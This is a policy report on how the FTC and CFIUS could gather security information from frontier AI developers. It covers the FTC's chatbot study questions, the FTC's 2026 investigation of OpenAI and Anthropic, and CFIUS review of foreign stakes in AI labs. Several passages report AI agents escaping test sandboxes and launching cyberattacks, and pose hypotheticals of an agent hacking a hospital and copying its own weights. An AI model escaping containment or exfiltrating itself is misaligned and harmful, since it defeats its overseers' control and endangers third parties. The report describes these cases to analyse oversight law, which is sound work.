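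The order contains 23 numbered questions, most of them about the period since January 2022. The first six cover the company itself, including its structure, its income by source, and the titles and numbers of employees who work on safety, AI ethics, training and testing. A company without publicly traded shares also had to list everyone with an ownership interest, the size of each stake, and any position the owner held in the company.

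Answers to this question could reveal foreign investors. OpenAI and xAI were private when the orders went out, and the FTC's instructions require a name and address for every owner. A foreign state's fund that held shares directly would appear on the list, but if it had invested through an American fund, only the American fund might appear. The FTC also didn't ask what technical information the owners received.

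Questions 7 to 10 are mostly about commerce and are less related to security. The companies had to list their companion products, including those still in development, and explain how they make money from these products and keep people talking to them. They had to report monthly users and time spent, broken down by age, and name the 100 most popular characters on any service that offers characters. The FTC also asked for their advertising claims and the reasoning behind their rules on sexual conversations.

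### Testing before release

Questions 11 and 12 are the most valuable part of the order for a security official. For each product, the company must name the underlying model and say who built it. If the company built the model, it must describe the training data and how it trained, tested, audited and red-teamed the model (red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find weaknesses). Snap, which has used OpenAI's technology in its chatbot, would have to identify OpenAI and hand over the relevant agreement.

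The FTC then asked how the company decided that a product was ready. This applies to the first version and to every later version with materially different or better abilities. For each assessment of negative impacts, the company must give:

- the version and its release date;
- the harms it looked for and found;
- the main measurements it used, and the thresholds a version had to meet;
- the safeguards it considered or tried, and why it rejected any of them;
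- the expertise of the people who did the work;
- the job title of whoever approved the release.

A specialist could learn a lot from truthful answers to these questions. The thresholds show how much risk a company was willing to accept, and the rejected safeguards show what it knew how to do but decided against. If a company lowered a threshold shortly before a release, the documents should show it. Few voluntary safety reports describe decisions a company might regret in this much detail.

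The order has no question specifically about weapons, hacking or a model's ability to act without human control, so a company could answer fully about children and say little about these subjects. It also covers models only as parts of companion products, so it would not cover a model that a developer used only for its own research, however capable that model was.

The FTC also asked for a single report rather than a new one before each release. The order covers the period up to the day the company fully complies, so a company that takes longer has to report on more of its recent versions. But the answers will mostly describe products that have already been released.

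### Monitoring after release

In questions 13 and 14, the FTC asked how each company spots harm after release, whether through automated filters, human reviewers or complaints, and which safeguards it then added, tested or removed. Asking about removals is useful because a company has little reason to announce that it has removed a safeguard.

Questions 15 and 16 cover the company's rules and its age checks. Part of question 15 asks for details of every output that the company has linked to a negative impact and every user message that broke a rule, including the date and what the company did about it. Chatbot rules commonly forbid requests for help with weapons or hacking, so a complete answer would include a record of attempted misuse by people in the United States. For a service with hundreds of millions of users, that answer would be enormous, so FTC staff have probably settled for samples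 or totals.

Question 17 covers complaints, including those from inside the company. The companies must produce all documents about concerns that employees, agents or contractors have raised over negative impacts, along with their own analysis and any remedies they considered. This is a good way to find dangers that a company has noticed but not fixed, but it only works for concerns that somebody wrote down. An employee's worry about stolen model weights also would not clearly count as a concern about a "negative impact".

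The remaining questions deal mainly with research on users and with their personal data. Question 22 requires companies to say where they store the data, who can access it, and how they monitor and log that access. A security official would ask about the same controls for model weights, but the FTC asked about them only for users' information. A foreign government might well want that information too, given what people tell chatbots.

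### How the studies score on the seven kinds of information

| Information | Partnerships study | Chatbot study |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests before release | No question | Tests for harmful effects, but nothing specific on weapons or hacking |
| Models that only staff use | Only if papers about the deal mentioned them | Only if planned for a companion product |
| Protection of model weights | No question on protection, but documents on partners' access to technology | No question |
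| Safety and security incidents | No question | Harmful outputs and complaints, but no question on break-ins |
| Training runs and computing capacity | Spending commitments and forecasts of future needs | Training data and methods, but not computing power |
| Foreign ownership and access | Only what companies had told foreign governments | Owners of unlisted companies, but not what those owners could see |
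| Insider threats | Engineers inside partner companies, but not their vetting | Concerns raised by staff, but nothing on vetting |

The table describes what the FTC asked for, which is the most its staff could have expected to receive. The chatbot study asked for more about testing, while the partnerships study asked for more about computing power and outsiders' access to technology. Only OpenAI and Alphabet received orders in both, so the government has answers from at most one of the studies for each of the other frontier developers. For example, the chatbot study didn't cover how Anthropic tests its models, and the partnerships study didn't cover where xAI gets its chips.

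The FTC never asked how a developer protects its model weights, whether anyone had broken into its systems, or how it vets people who could copy its technology. Voluntary answers are least reliable on these questions because they are the ones that could embarrass a developer most and that interest the government most.

The omissions make sense for an agency that was studying competition and children's safety, but they may have been easy to fix. The FTC was already asking about engineers who worked inside partner companies, and could have also asked which of those engineers could copy model weights. In the chatbot study, it could have asked for the results of any test involving weapons or cyberattacks.

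### No chatbot report by December 2026

The public has learned much less from the chatbot study. By early December 2026, almost 15 months after issuing the orders, the FTC had published its questions but no findings.

In June 2026 Ferguson told the regulatory news service MLex (2026) that he expected to release the report sometime in 2027. He said these studies usually take about five years, and the FTC had chosen a small group of companies so that its report wouldn't describe an industry that no longer existed. The companies were cooperating and were already sending data. Their original deadline had passed around the end of October 2025, so FTC staff had probably agreed to let them answer in stages.

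Government staff may therefore have had detailed accounts of safety testing at OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI for months. Outsiders can't tell how complete those accounts are, or whether anyone who understands dangerous capabilities has read them. Ferguson hoped the eventual report would help Congress and state legislatures, but according to MLex, more than 35 states had already introduced or passed restrictions on companion chatbots.

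Ferguson also wanted the study to come before any lawsuits. "I don't want to learn about the market through enforcement", he told MLex. The report was still unpublished at the end of September. By then, the FTC was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over possible dangers from AI (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, 2026).

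## The FTC's 2026 investigation of safety incidents

On October 14, 2026, the FTC ordered OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over documents about security incidents, which it had not asked about in either of its AI studies. It used civil investigative demands (CIDs), as it must when it investigates whether a company has treated consumers unfairly or deceptively.

### How a CID differs from a 6(b) order

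Congress gave the FTC the power to issue civil investigative demands (CIDs) in 1980. The agency can send a CID to anyone who may have information relevant to an unfair or deceptive practice or an antitrust violation, even if the recipient isn't a suspect. Each demand must state what conduct the FTC is investigating and which law that conduct may have broken. A commissioner must personally sign it, under a resolution of the commission.

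| | 6(b) order | CID |
|---|---|---|
| What the FTC needs first | A subject it wants to study | A possible violation of the law |
| Who can receive one | Most businesses, but probably not nonprofits | Any person or organization with relevant information |
| What the FTC can demand | Written reports and answers, with supporting documents | Documents, objects, written answers and spoken testimony |
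| Number of recipients | Usually nine at most | No such limit |
| Cost of ignoring it | $698 a day, then a court order | A court order |
| Usual result | A published report | A closed file, a settlement or a lawsuit |

Testimony may be the most important difference. An FTC investigator puts the witness under oath, and a stenographer records the answers. The witness may bring a lawyer, but nobody else from the company may attend. The lawyer can advise the witness in confidence and object if the law protects an answer, but may not otherwise interrupt. If a witness refuses to answer for fear of self-incrimination, the government can grant immunity and compel the testimony. Witnesses can change the transcript afterwards, but the investigator records each change and the reason for it.

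Oral questioning would help a government that doesn't know exactly what to ask. Lawyers go over a written report before the FTC sees it, and a vague sentence can go unclarified for months. An investigator who hears a vague answer can ask a follow-up question immediately.

When the FTC uses a CID to demand documents, someone who knows the facts must swear that the company has produced everything the CID covers. The FTC can also serve a CID on a person abroad, such as a foreign contractor, but a US court can enforce it only if the court has jurisdiction over that person.

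As with a 6(b) order, a company normally has at most 20 days to petition the commissioners, so OpenAI and Anthropic had until about November 3 unless FTC staff gave them a different deadline.

According to JD Supra's *The Art of Responding to an FTC CID*, a civil investigative demand (CID) is only a first step, and the FTC may close the investigation without further action. If the commissioners have "reason to believe" that a company is breaking the law, they can bring a case before the agency's own administrative judge or ask a federal court for an injunction. The company can also settle without admitting liability.

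### From a quiet inquiry to demands for testimony

The FTC normally keeps its investigations secret until it files a complaint, but it can reveal one if it thinks the public interest requires it. On September 30, after the New York Post reported the AI investigation, an FTC spokesperson confirmed it and told CBS News that it had begun in the summer.

The investigation's exact starting date is unclear. A senior FTC official told the Post that Ferguson had opened it "a few weeks ago" and that he had done so before the Hugging Face incident (Constantin, 2026, *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify*). OpenAI disclosed its part in that incident on July 21, so an investigation opened before the disclosure would have been at least ten weeks old by September 30, longer than "a few weeks" suggests.

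The date the investigation began affects what other companies will conclude from it. If the FTC began investigating OpenAI only after OpenAI disclosed an incident, other companies may decide not to disclose their own. If the investigation came first, OpenAI's disclosure didn't cause it.

By the autumn, both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that agents had escaped from test environments and carried out cyberattacks. In late September, Axios reported that the two companies and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of potential security incidents, some of them previously undisclosed (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*). A potential incident may turn out to be nothing, so the total gives little indication of how many were serious.

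The October 14 demands ran to more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, cites a person familiar with them who said that they covered four subjects:

- security incidents;
- safeguarding practices;
- marketing materials;
- privacy policies.

A spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas the next day and said they concerned potential consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The FTC has not published the demands, so the only public account of the questions is second-hand.

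On October 26 the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson told Curi (2026) that individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands, but the agency didn't name the companies (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). No lawsuit or settlement appears to have followed by early December.

### Why the FTC is interested in METR

The FTC also plans to request information from METR, a nonprofit that tests models for frontier developers. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) describes METR as a subject of the investigation, but Curi's source said only that the FTC would send demands to other AI organizations later.

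The FTC's power over METR is much clearer if METR is a witness than if it is a suspect. The FTC can send a CID to any legal entity, so METR's nonprofit status doesn't excuse it from handing over relevant evidence about someone else's conduct. The FTC would find it harder to accuse METR itself of a violation, because METR probably falls outside the FTC Act's definition of a corporation. Reason (2026) made a similar objection when the FTC investigated another nonprofit, Media Matters.

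METR's files could be very useful to FTC staff because an outside evaluator may have recorded a weakness that the developer played down, and staff could compare the two accounts. But METR depends on developers' trust to get access to their models. If companies come to see it as a way for investigators to reach their secrets, they may share less with it.

### When an escaped agent becomes a consumer protection case

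Suppose a developer tests an unreleased agent in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it off the internet. The agent escapes, breaks into a hospital's server and copies patients' records. The FTC Act doesn't forbid containment failures as such, so the agency would have to show that the developer acted deceptively or unfairly.

A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material, meaning likely to affect the consumer's choices. If the developer's website promised customers that agents being tested could not reach the internet, and staff knew that earlier agents had done so, the FTC would have a good case. It would not need to prove that anyone was hurt. The case would be weaker if the promise appeared only in a technical paper that few customers read, or if the company had said only that it took containment seriously.

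The FTC may be willing to look beyond explicit promises. In 2026 it proposed a policy on AI companies that secretly distort their models' answers for ideological reasons, arguing that such conduct could contradict "explicit and implicit" claims about what an AI system is suitable for. By the same reasoning, a company that sells an agent for handling private files implies that the agent won't attack other people's computers. But the model that attacked the hospital was unreleased, and claims about a product the company sells don't automatically cover it.

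Unfairness doesn't depend on what the company said. The FTC must show three things:

1. The practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury.
3. Benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

The hospital's patients could not protect themselves, and many had probably never heard of the developer. If earlier agents had escaped through the same hole and the company had left it open to save time, all three conditions for an unfair practice could be met. A single escape despite careful precautions would be much harder to call unfair.

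A federal appeals court accepted a similar argument about ordinary hacking in 2015, when it let the FTC pursue the hotel company Wyndham for poor security after hackers stole customers' payment details. Three years later, another appeals court threw out an FTC order against the medical laboratory LabMD because the order required "reasonable" security without saying what that meant. An order about AI containment would face the same problem, since engineers disagree about what good containment is.

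Suppose instead that the agent copies its own weights to another server inside the company's network, and staff shut it down. No consumer has lost anything, and the company has broken no promise. A security official would be very worried, but the FTC would probably have no case. It could argue that the next attempt was likely to hurt consumers, but its own policy on unfairness excludes speculative harm. The same applies if a foreign spy steals the weights, because the theft could do great damage to the country without harming the company's customers in any way a court would recognize.

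The FTC can still ask about such events while investigating something else. A document about an internal escape may show that the company knew its sandbox was weak, which would make the document relevant to the hospital case. So the agency can probably collect more information about containment than it could use in a lawsuit.

Others are already suing AI companies under consumer law. On the day the FTC sent its demands, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users about the safety of its chatbot. Two weeks earlier, a public interest law group had sued the company over the Hugging Face breach, calling its conduct an "unfair business practice". If either suit succeeds, the FTC will find it easier to defend its own approach.

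### Whether Anthropic was singled out

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny, and that the FTC's investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models. The prospectus became public on October 26, the same day the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Curi wrote that the administration's focus on the company appeared to confirm the warning.

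The FTC says it is conducting a consumer protection investigation of several companies, and its actions so far mostly fit that description. OpenAI received a document demand of about the same length as Anthropic's on the same day, and the agency says it has demanded testimony from people at other companies too. The October timing proves little, because officials had been telling reporters since September that they planned to question executives.

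Some of Ferguson's statements give Anthropic a better argument. In September he accused AI companies of frightening Americans so that politicians would build a regulatory "moat" against smaller competitors. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for safety rules while seeking antitrust exemptions, which would let them agree on limits to AI development. Asking the government for new rules is political speech, which the Constitution protects even if the motive is selfish.

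Ferguson also co-chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force, which in early October responded to Anthropic's allegedly "fraudulent" use of government systems by ordering all AI companies to report incidents immediately. An official who has taken part in one dispute with a company will find it harder to look neutral when he investigates it in another.

The investigation's scope is also in some doubt. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) cites a source who described it as a broad inquiry into the safety of AI systems. The FTC has no general power to use CIDs for such an inquiry. If consumer protection turned out to be a pretext for investigating AI safety in general, a company could challenge the demands without proving that anyone wanted to punish it.

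### What Media Matters won against the FTC

A company that believes the FTC is punishing it for its opinions can cite *Media Matters v. FTC*. Media Matters is a liberal group that monitors conservative media. It published an article criticizing Elon Musk and his social network X, and the FTC later began investigating whether advertisers had organized illegal boycotts.

In May 2025 the FTC sent Media Matters a civil investigative demand (CID) for its budgets, its research on digital advertising, and the data and code behind that research. The FTC also demanded all of Media Matters' communications about requests to label content as hate speech or misinformation, according to the D.C. Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court in Washington. Media Matters sued the FTC on June 23 (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*).

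In August, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan temporarily barred the FTC from enforcing the demand. She found that the agency had probably acted from "retaliatory animus" (quoted by Media Matters). The evidence of motive included officials' public statements. ACLU of D.C.'s *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* describes several in which Ferguson and others talked about investigating progressives who were supposedly trying to silence conservatives.

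In October 2025 the appeals court voted two to one to reject the FTC's request to suspend the judge's order. Recipients of a CID usually can't object in court until the FTC takes them there, but according to Notice & Comment, the majority relied on earlier cases that let people bring free speech challenges sooner. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, an advocacy group, cites two unanimous Supreme Court decisions in support of early challenges. *Axon v. FTC* (2023) allowed companies to bring some constitutional claims against the agency without waiting for it to finish, and *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026) recognized that a subpoena can itself harm free speech.

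The appeals court's decision was narrow. The majority stressed the "early stage" of the case and its "unique and (thus far) undisputed facts", as quoted in MediaPost's *Court Preserves Block On FTC Probe Of Media Matters*. The dissenting judge, Justin Walker, called the evidence of retaliation "sparse", according to Today's General Counsel's *Appeals Court Backs Media Matters in FTC Subpoena Fight*.

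The FTC withdrew the demand on April 16, 2026. It told the court that a settlement with three advertising agencies had resolved the matter, and asked to drop its appeal. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker reports that Media Matters at first planned to oppose the request, accusing the FTC of trying to avoid losing. Media Matters later declared a complete victory. The October 2025 ruling concerned only whether to suspend the judge's order, so other companies can cite it in their arguments but can't treat it as a settled rule.

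Anthropic would have a harder case than Media Matters. The FTC wanted Media Matters' research and its communications about other people's speech, whereas it wants Anthropic's records of security incidents, some of which the company has reported itself. A judge would see an obvious reason to ask for those records, whatever Ferguson thinks of Anthropic's politics. Anthropic would have a stronger case if it could show that the FTC ignored similar incidents at companies that stayed out of the debate.

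### How much control the president has over the FTC

Congress designed the FTC to be partly independent of the White House. No more than three of its five commissioners may belong to the same party, and by law the president may remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court upheld that limit on removal in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*.

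In March 2025 Trump dismissed both Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without claiming any of these grounds. Slaughter sued, and in September 2025 the Supreme Court let her removal stand while it considered *Trump v. Slaughter*. In December it heard arguments on whether to overrule the 1935 decision, and most of the justices sounded ready to side with Trump.

The constitutional question matters more for future commissioners than for this investigation, because the dismissals had already removed the members most likely to object. The commissioners voted 2–0 to approve the proposed policy on ideological distortion. Ferguson said in the announcement that the final policy would advance Trump's goal of expanding American dominance in AI.

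Presidential control could make the FTC more useful for national security. A chairman who works closely with the White House is more likely to know what worries security officials, and can ask companies about it. But presidential control also gives companies more reason to distrust the FTC's questions, and it could help them in court. If the agency answers to the president and his advisers, a judge looking for a retaliatory motive may pay more attention to what they have said about a company.

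### What the demands could reveal

The demands cover security incidents and safeguards, the two subjects on which the FTC's studies were weakest. A complete answer about security incidents should include what happened, when the company noticed and whom it told. Documents about safeguards should show which protections were in place and which ones staff requested but didn't get. Since some of the escaped agents were unreleased models, the files should also describe systems that the chatbot study didn't cover.

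They may also contain information about the protection of model weights, if an agent or intruder came near the weights, and about insider threats, if an incident involved an employee. They are less likely to cover foreign investors or computing capacity, which have little to do with the four subjects in the demands.

A CID also covers only documents that already exist, so the FTC will get no warning of the next incident unless it keeps sending new CIDs. Only two developers are known to have received document demands. Google, Meta and xAI may have had similar incidents, but the government won't find out about them from OpenAI's files.

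### What the threat of a lawsuit does to candor

Antitrust magazine (2017) advised lawyers that FTC staff are skeptical of what the target of an investigation tells them and give more weight to documents that employees wrote in the ordinary course of business. A message an engineer sent on the night of an escape, before anyone expected an investigation, is probably the most honest account the government will get.

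Later documents will be more guarded. Once a company expects a lawsuit, more of its incident reviews are likely to be privileged, and employees learn to discuss bad news by phone. The company's written answers will be careful too. Venable's *Advertising Law Tool Kit* (2026) recommends sending written arguments with the documents to "properly frame" them. None of this is dishonest, but a security official would want an engineer's frank guess about what might go wrong next, and a company facing litigation has good reason to leave such guesses out of its answers.

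The investigation may also discourage voluntary cooperation, because an employee who writes a candid report for CAISI or another developer now has to consider that the FTC might use it as evidence. A 6(b) study creates less of this fear because it doesn't start from a suspected violation, although the answers could still lead the FTC to suspect one.

On the other hand, the threat of a lawsuit can make a company hand over facts it would not have volunteered. The company must swear that its search was complete, and a misleading answer could hurt it more than the incident itself. Antitrust magazine warned that agency staff who catch a company misstating facts will doubt what it tells them later. So the FTC will probably get a fuller record of known incidents than a voluntary request would produce, but fewer opinions about unknown ones.

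A settlement could eventually provide more regular information. The FTC's data security settlements have often lasted 20 years and required an independent expert to assess the company every two years. A similar order for a frontier developer could give the FTC regular reports about containment, with a civil penalty for each violation of the order. But two years is a long time between reports on AI, and the FTC could get such an order only if the company agreed to the terms or lost in court.

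## How CFIUS reviews foreign money in AI companies

CFIUS can question an AI company that has broken no law, because a foreign investment is enough to justify a review, whereas the FTC can compel testimony about a company's security incidents only when it is investigating a possible violation. CFIUS officials ask whether the investment would endanger national security, which can lead them to examine the developer's research in detail. They review only investment coming into the United States. The Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), proposed in October, concern American investment abroad.

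### Which deals CFIUS can review

A covered transaction is a deal that CFIUS has the legal power to review. Any deal that could give a foreign person control of a US business qualifies, whatever the business does. For example, the sector tables in CFIUS's annual report for 2025 include a 2024 filing about a maker of bread or tortillas. Control means the power to decide important matters, such as whether to sell the company's main assets or dismiss its senior managers, and an investor can have it without owning most of the shares.

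Frontier developers seldom offer outsiders control. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders has 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters, and an independent trust elects the majority of the board. Even a very large foreign shareholder would struggle to control such a company, so CFIUS has to rely mainly on its rules for minority stakes.

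Congress added those rules in 2018. They apply to any TID US business, meaning a US company that deals in critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The stake can be of any size. Under the regulation in FindLaw's *Covered investment*, CFIUS can review it if it gives the foreign investor any of these:

- access to important technical information that isn't public;
- a seat on the board, a right to observe its meetings, or a right to nominate somebody;
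- a say, other than by voting shares, in important decisions about critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive data.

Financial results don't count as technical information, so the rule doesn't cover a fund that receives only those results. Some investors from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain are exempt from the rules on minority stakes.

A foreigner who invests through an American fund can still face a CFIUS review. In one example from the eCFR, a foreigner sits on a fund's advisory board but gets no technical information, board rights or influence at the company the fund has invested in. CFIUS can't review that indirect stake, but it could if the foreigner received the company's technical secrets through the fund.

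A frontier developer with a popular chatbot is probably a TID US business. The category includes companies that hold certain kinds of identifiable data, such as health information, on more than a million people, and many people ask chatbots about their illnesses. Anyone who wants to invest in xAI now has to buy into SpaceX, which qualifies regardless of user data because it builds rockets and so deals in critical technologies.

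### When the parties must file

Most filings are voluntary. Investors file because clearance gives them a safe harbor, meaning CFIUS won't reopen the deal unless the parties misled it or broke a promise. HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026) notes that CFIUS's power to review an uncleared deal never expires, so a fund that acquired a board seat at an AI lab in 2023 without filing might have to defend it in 2033.

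The rules in eCFR's *Mandatory declarations* require a filing, at least 30 days before the deal closes, in two situations:

- **A foreign government's investor buys a large stake.** It must be acquiring at least 25 percent of the votes in a TID US business, and a single foreign government must hold at least 49 percent of the votes in the investor.
- **The company makes a critical technology that it would need a US license to export to the investor.** The deal must also give the investor control or one of the rights listed above, but the stake can be tiny.

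Sovereign wealth funds usually hold far less than 25 percent of a frontier developer, so whether they must file depends on the export license requirement. The investor's own shareholders matter too. In one example in the regulations, a buyer must file because exports to its 25 percent shareholder's country need a license, even though exports to the buyer's own country do not.

Whether the parties must file normally depends on the technology's status when they sign a binding agreement. If the government starts controlling the technology a week later, they don't have to file, although CFIUS may still be able to review the deal.

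### From filing to decision

The parties can file a short declaration or a full notice.

| Stage | Time limit | Possible results |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | 30 days | Clearance, a request for a full notice, a review that CFIUS starts itself, or no decision |
| Review of a full notice | 45 days | Clearance or an investigation |
| Investigation | 45 days, plus 15 in extraordinary circumstances | Clearance, with or without conditions, or referral to the president |
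| President's decision | 15 days | The president blocks the deal, orders a sale or lets the deal stand |

A case that goes through every stage takes up to 120 days from the date CFIUS accepts the notice. The clock restarts if the parties withdraw their notice and file again, as they did with 51 of the 207 notices in 2025. Government shutdowns also stop the clock, and recent ones stopped it for more than 120 days in total.

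The Treasury Department's 2020 rules list what a notice must contain. The US company describes its products, its government contracts, any critical technologies it makes, and its plan for protecting its systems against cyberattacks. The investor names its owners up to the ultimate parent, explains what it intends to do with the business, and discloses any foreign government's role. The investor also gives personal details of its directors and senior officers, which the government can use for background checks. The cybersecurity plan would especially interest a security official, because the FTC didn't request one in either of its AI studies.

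CFIUS staff then ask follow-up questions, and the parties have three business days to answer unless they get an extension. CFIUS can reject the notice if they don't answer, so an investor waiting to put in billions of dollars has good reason to press the company to cooperate.

The answers also reach people who are more likely to understand them than the FTC's lawyers. The Departments of Defense, Energy, Commerce and Homeland Security are members of CFIUS, and the Director of National Intelligence assesses the threat. In 2025 the Treasury set up an office of scientists, engineers and data specialists to help examine deals. By law CFIUS must keep what it receives confidential, including the fact that anyone has filed.

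Staffing may limit how much of this expertise any one case gets. Covington's *Update on Current CFIUS Operations and Key Takeaways from 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes heavy turnover, a backlog from the 2026 shutdown, and a small group of experienced officials who also run several newer security programs. Simple cases still move on time, but complicated ones have slowed, and a sovereign fund's investment in a frontier developer would probably be complicated.

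If a company won't answer, CFIUS can issue a subpoena. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) notes that a November 2024 rule further defined CFIUS's enforcement powers and set new penalties. The rule made subpoenas easier to use, including against outsiders who aren't part of the deal, and let CFIUS ask more about deals that nobody had filed. The maximum penalties are now:

- **A material misstatement or omission:** $5 million for each violation
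- **Failing to make a mandatory filing:** $5 million or the value of the deal, whichever is greater
- **Breaking a mitigation agreement:** $5 million, the value of the deal or the value of the violator's stake, whichever is greatest

An investor that hid a $15 billion purchase could therefore owe $15 billion, compared with $698 a day for ignoring the FTC. CFIUS seldom uses these powers fully. It formally found two failures to make mandatory filings in 2025, but according to Fenwick's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report Key Statistics and Trends*, it imposed no monetary penalties that year.

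Investors probably worry more about losing the deal. Kirkland & Ellis (2026) counts four presidential decisions in 2024 and 2025. Even a presidential order may not end the matter quickly. In February 2026 the Justice Department sued two Chinese companies that the president had ordered to sell their interests in Jupiter Systems, an American maker of video displays for control rooms. Dechert reports that the department called it the first federal court case of its kind.

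### Why it matters whether a model is export-controlled

Critical technologies have a narrow meaning in CFIUS's rules. The definition mostly refers to existing export control lists, and Latham & Watkins' *CFIUS Key Questions Answered* (2025) gives examples such as defense articles, nuclear technologies and dangerous toxins. A model doesn't become a critical technology just because it can break into computers or help design a virus. It has to fit one of the listed categories, and these seem the most likely:

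- items on the Commerce Control List that the Commerce Department restricts for certain reasons, including regional stability;
- "emerging and foundational technologies" that Commerce restricts under section 1758 of a 2018 law, the Export Control Reform Act.

In January 2025 the Biden administration added model weights to the Commerce list. The control covered unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a threshold at or above the largest training runs by then. Because the control's stated purposes included regional stability, it would have made those weights critical technologies. It also applied to nearly every country, so most foreign funds would have had to file with CFIUS before taking even a board observer's seat at a company with such a model.

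The Trump administration dropped the rule on May 13, 2025, two days before most of its requirements were due to apply. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the rule as rescinded, while Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a policy of not enforcing it. The difference could matter because CFIUS's definition of critical technologies depends on what is on the export control list. If the entry for model weights is formally still on that list, a lawyer could argue that the weights are still critical technologies even though nobody enforces the control. CFIUS isn't known to have taken this position.

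On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license for any export of its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Under the letter, giving a foreign person access counted as an export, even if that person worked for Anthropic in the United States. Anthropic couldn't block only foreign users at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. Bloomberg published the confidential letter four days later.

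On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of named organizations without a license, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He later withdrew the June 12 controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports.

There is a good argument that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were critical technologies while the controls lasted. The letter cited a rule on foreign military intelligence, which wouldn't be enough to meet CFIUS's definition, but it also cited section 1758, which the definition names. *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), a June 18 letter from members of the House published by Rep. Liccardo's office, likewise described the action as using powers over emerging and foundational technologies.

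The main objection is that section 1758 requires several agencies to identify a technology together, after giving the public a chance to comment, before Commerce controls it. There is no sign that they did this for Anthropic's models. S&P Global reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, told a congressional hearing in July that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks, and pointed to CAISI as the body that assesses models. That is some evidence of technical review, but it isn't the process in the statute. However, section 1758 expressly lets Commerce impose a control by telling a company that it needs a license, which is what Lutnick did.

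The letter may also have been unlawful for other reasons. Harvard Law Review doubts that answering a foreigner's questions over the internet counts as exporting a model, because the user never receives the weights. A customer with staff in Canada sued over the directive. If a court found the whole control invalid, it would be hard to argue that the models had been critical technologies.

With the controls gone, frontier models are probably not critical technologies as of December 2026. The letter could still matter for an investment signed while it was in force, but Anthropic's $65 billion funding round had been reported by June 1. Some developers may make other critical technologies, such as advanced AI chips, which are on the Commerce list. A developer that designs its own chips may therefore have to file when a foreign investor gains rights.

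CFIUS's authority over AI models could grow quickly. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could put models in a holding category on its control list, which would probably bring them within CFIUS's definition of critical technologies. In a strategy released in August 2026, the White House also promised to expand CFIUS's jurisdiction over these technologies, according to Covington.

### A sovereign fund buys 3 percent of a lab

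Suppose a foreign government's investment fund pays $15 billion for 3 percent of a private American AI lab. The lab is a TID US business because of the data it holds on users of its popular chatbot, but it makes no critical technologies. The fund comes from a country whose investors aren't exempt.

At first the fund only owns shares. It has neither control of the lab nor any of the rights that make a minority stake reviewable, so CFIUS can't review the purchase. But staff can check whether the fund has other rights. If they read about the investment in the press, they can ask for the contract, any side letters, and details of other business between the fund and the lab. They might find that the fund is also paying for a data center and expects technical updates in return. If they find nothing, they will have learned who owns the shares but will have no reason to ask about the lab's models.

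A year later the lab lets the fund send an observer to board meetings. This change in the fund's rights is enough for CFIUS to review the investment, even though the fund has bought no new shares. Filing is still voluntary, but if the lab's models were critical technologies that needed an export license for the fund's country, the parties would have to file at least 30 days before the observer's rights took effect.

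CFIUS can now ask what the observer will see. Observers don't vote, but they often receive the same papers as directors. An AI lab's board might discuss planned training runs, worrying test results or a recent break-in. Staff could ask for examples of past board papers, the observer's links to the foreign government, and the lab's rules for keeping observers out of sensitive discussions. To give a convincing answer, the lab would have to tell the government which secrets its board discusses.

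The fund then negotiates regular technical briefings and sends two engineers to work with the lab's researchers. CFIUS lists technical access separately from board rights, so it would probably treat this as a new covered transaction even if it had already cleared the fund's board observer. The fund would now be wise to file voluntarily, because otherwise it would risk having to sell its stake.

CFIUS judges risk by considering the threat from the investor, the weaknesses of the US business, and what would happen if the investor exploited them. Staff could therefore ask who can copy the lab's model weights, how the lab records access to them, how it vets visiting engineers, and whether anyone has tried to steal from it. They could also ask what the models can do, because a stolen model would be much more dangerous if it could write new cyberattacks. That gives them a reason to request test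 results, including results for unreleased models that the visiting engineers could access.

The government can learn more about the lab when the foreign investor has more access to it. If the lab kept the two engineers away from its unreleased models, it would be safer, but CFIUS would have less reason to ask about those models. If the fund gave up its observer and briefings before anyone filed, CFIUS might lose the power to review the fund's stake.

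### Rain AI, Cerebras and the Gulf funds

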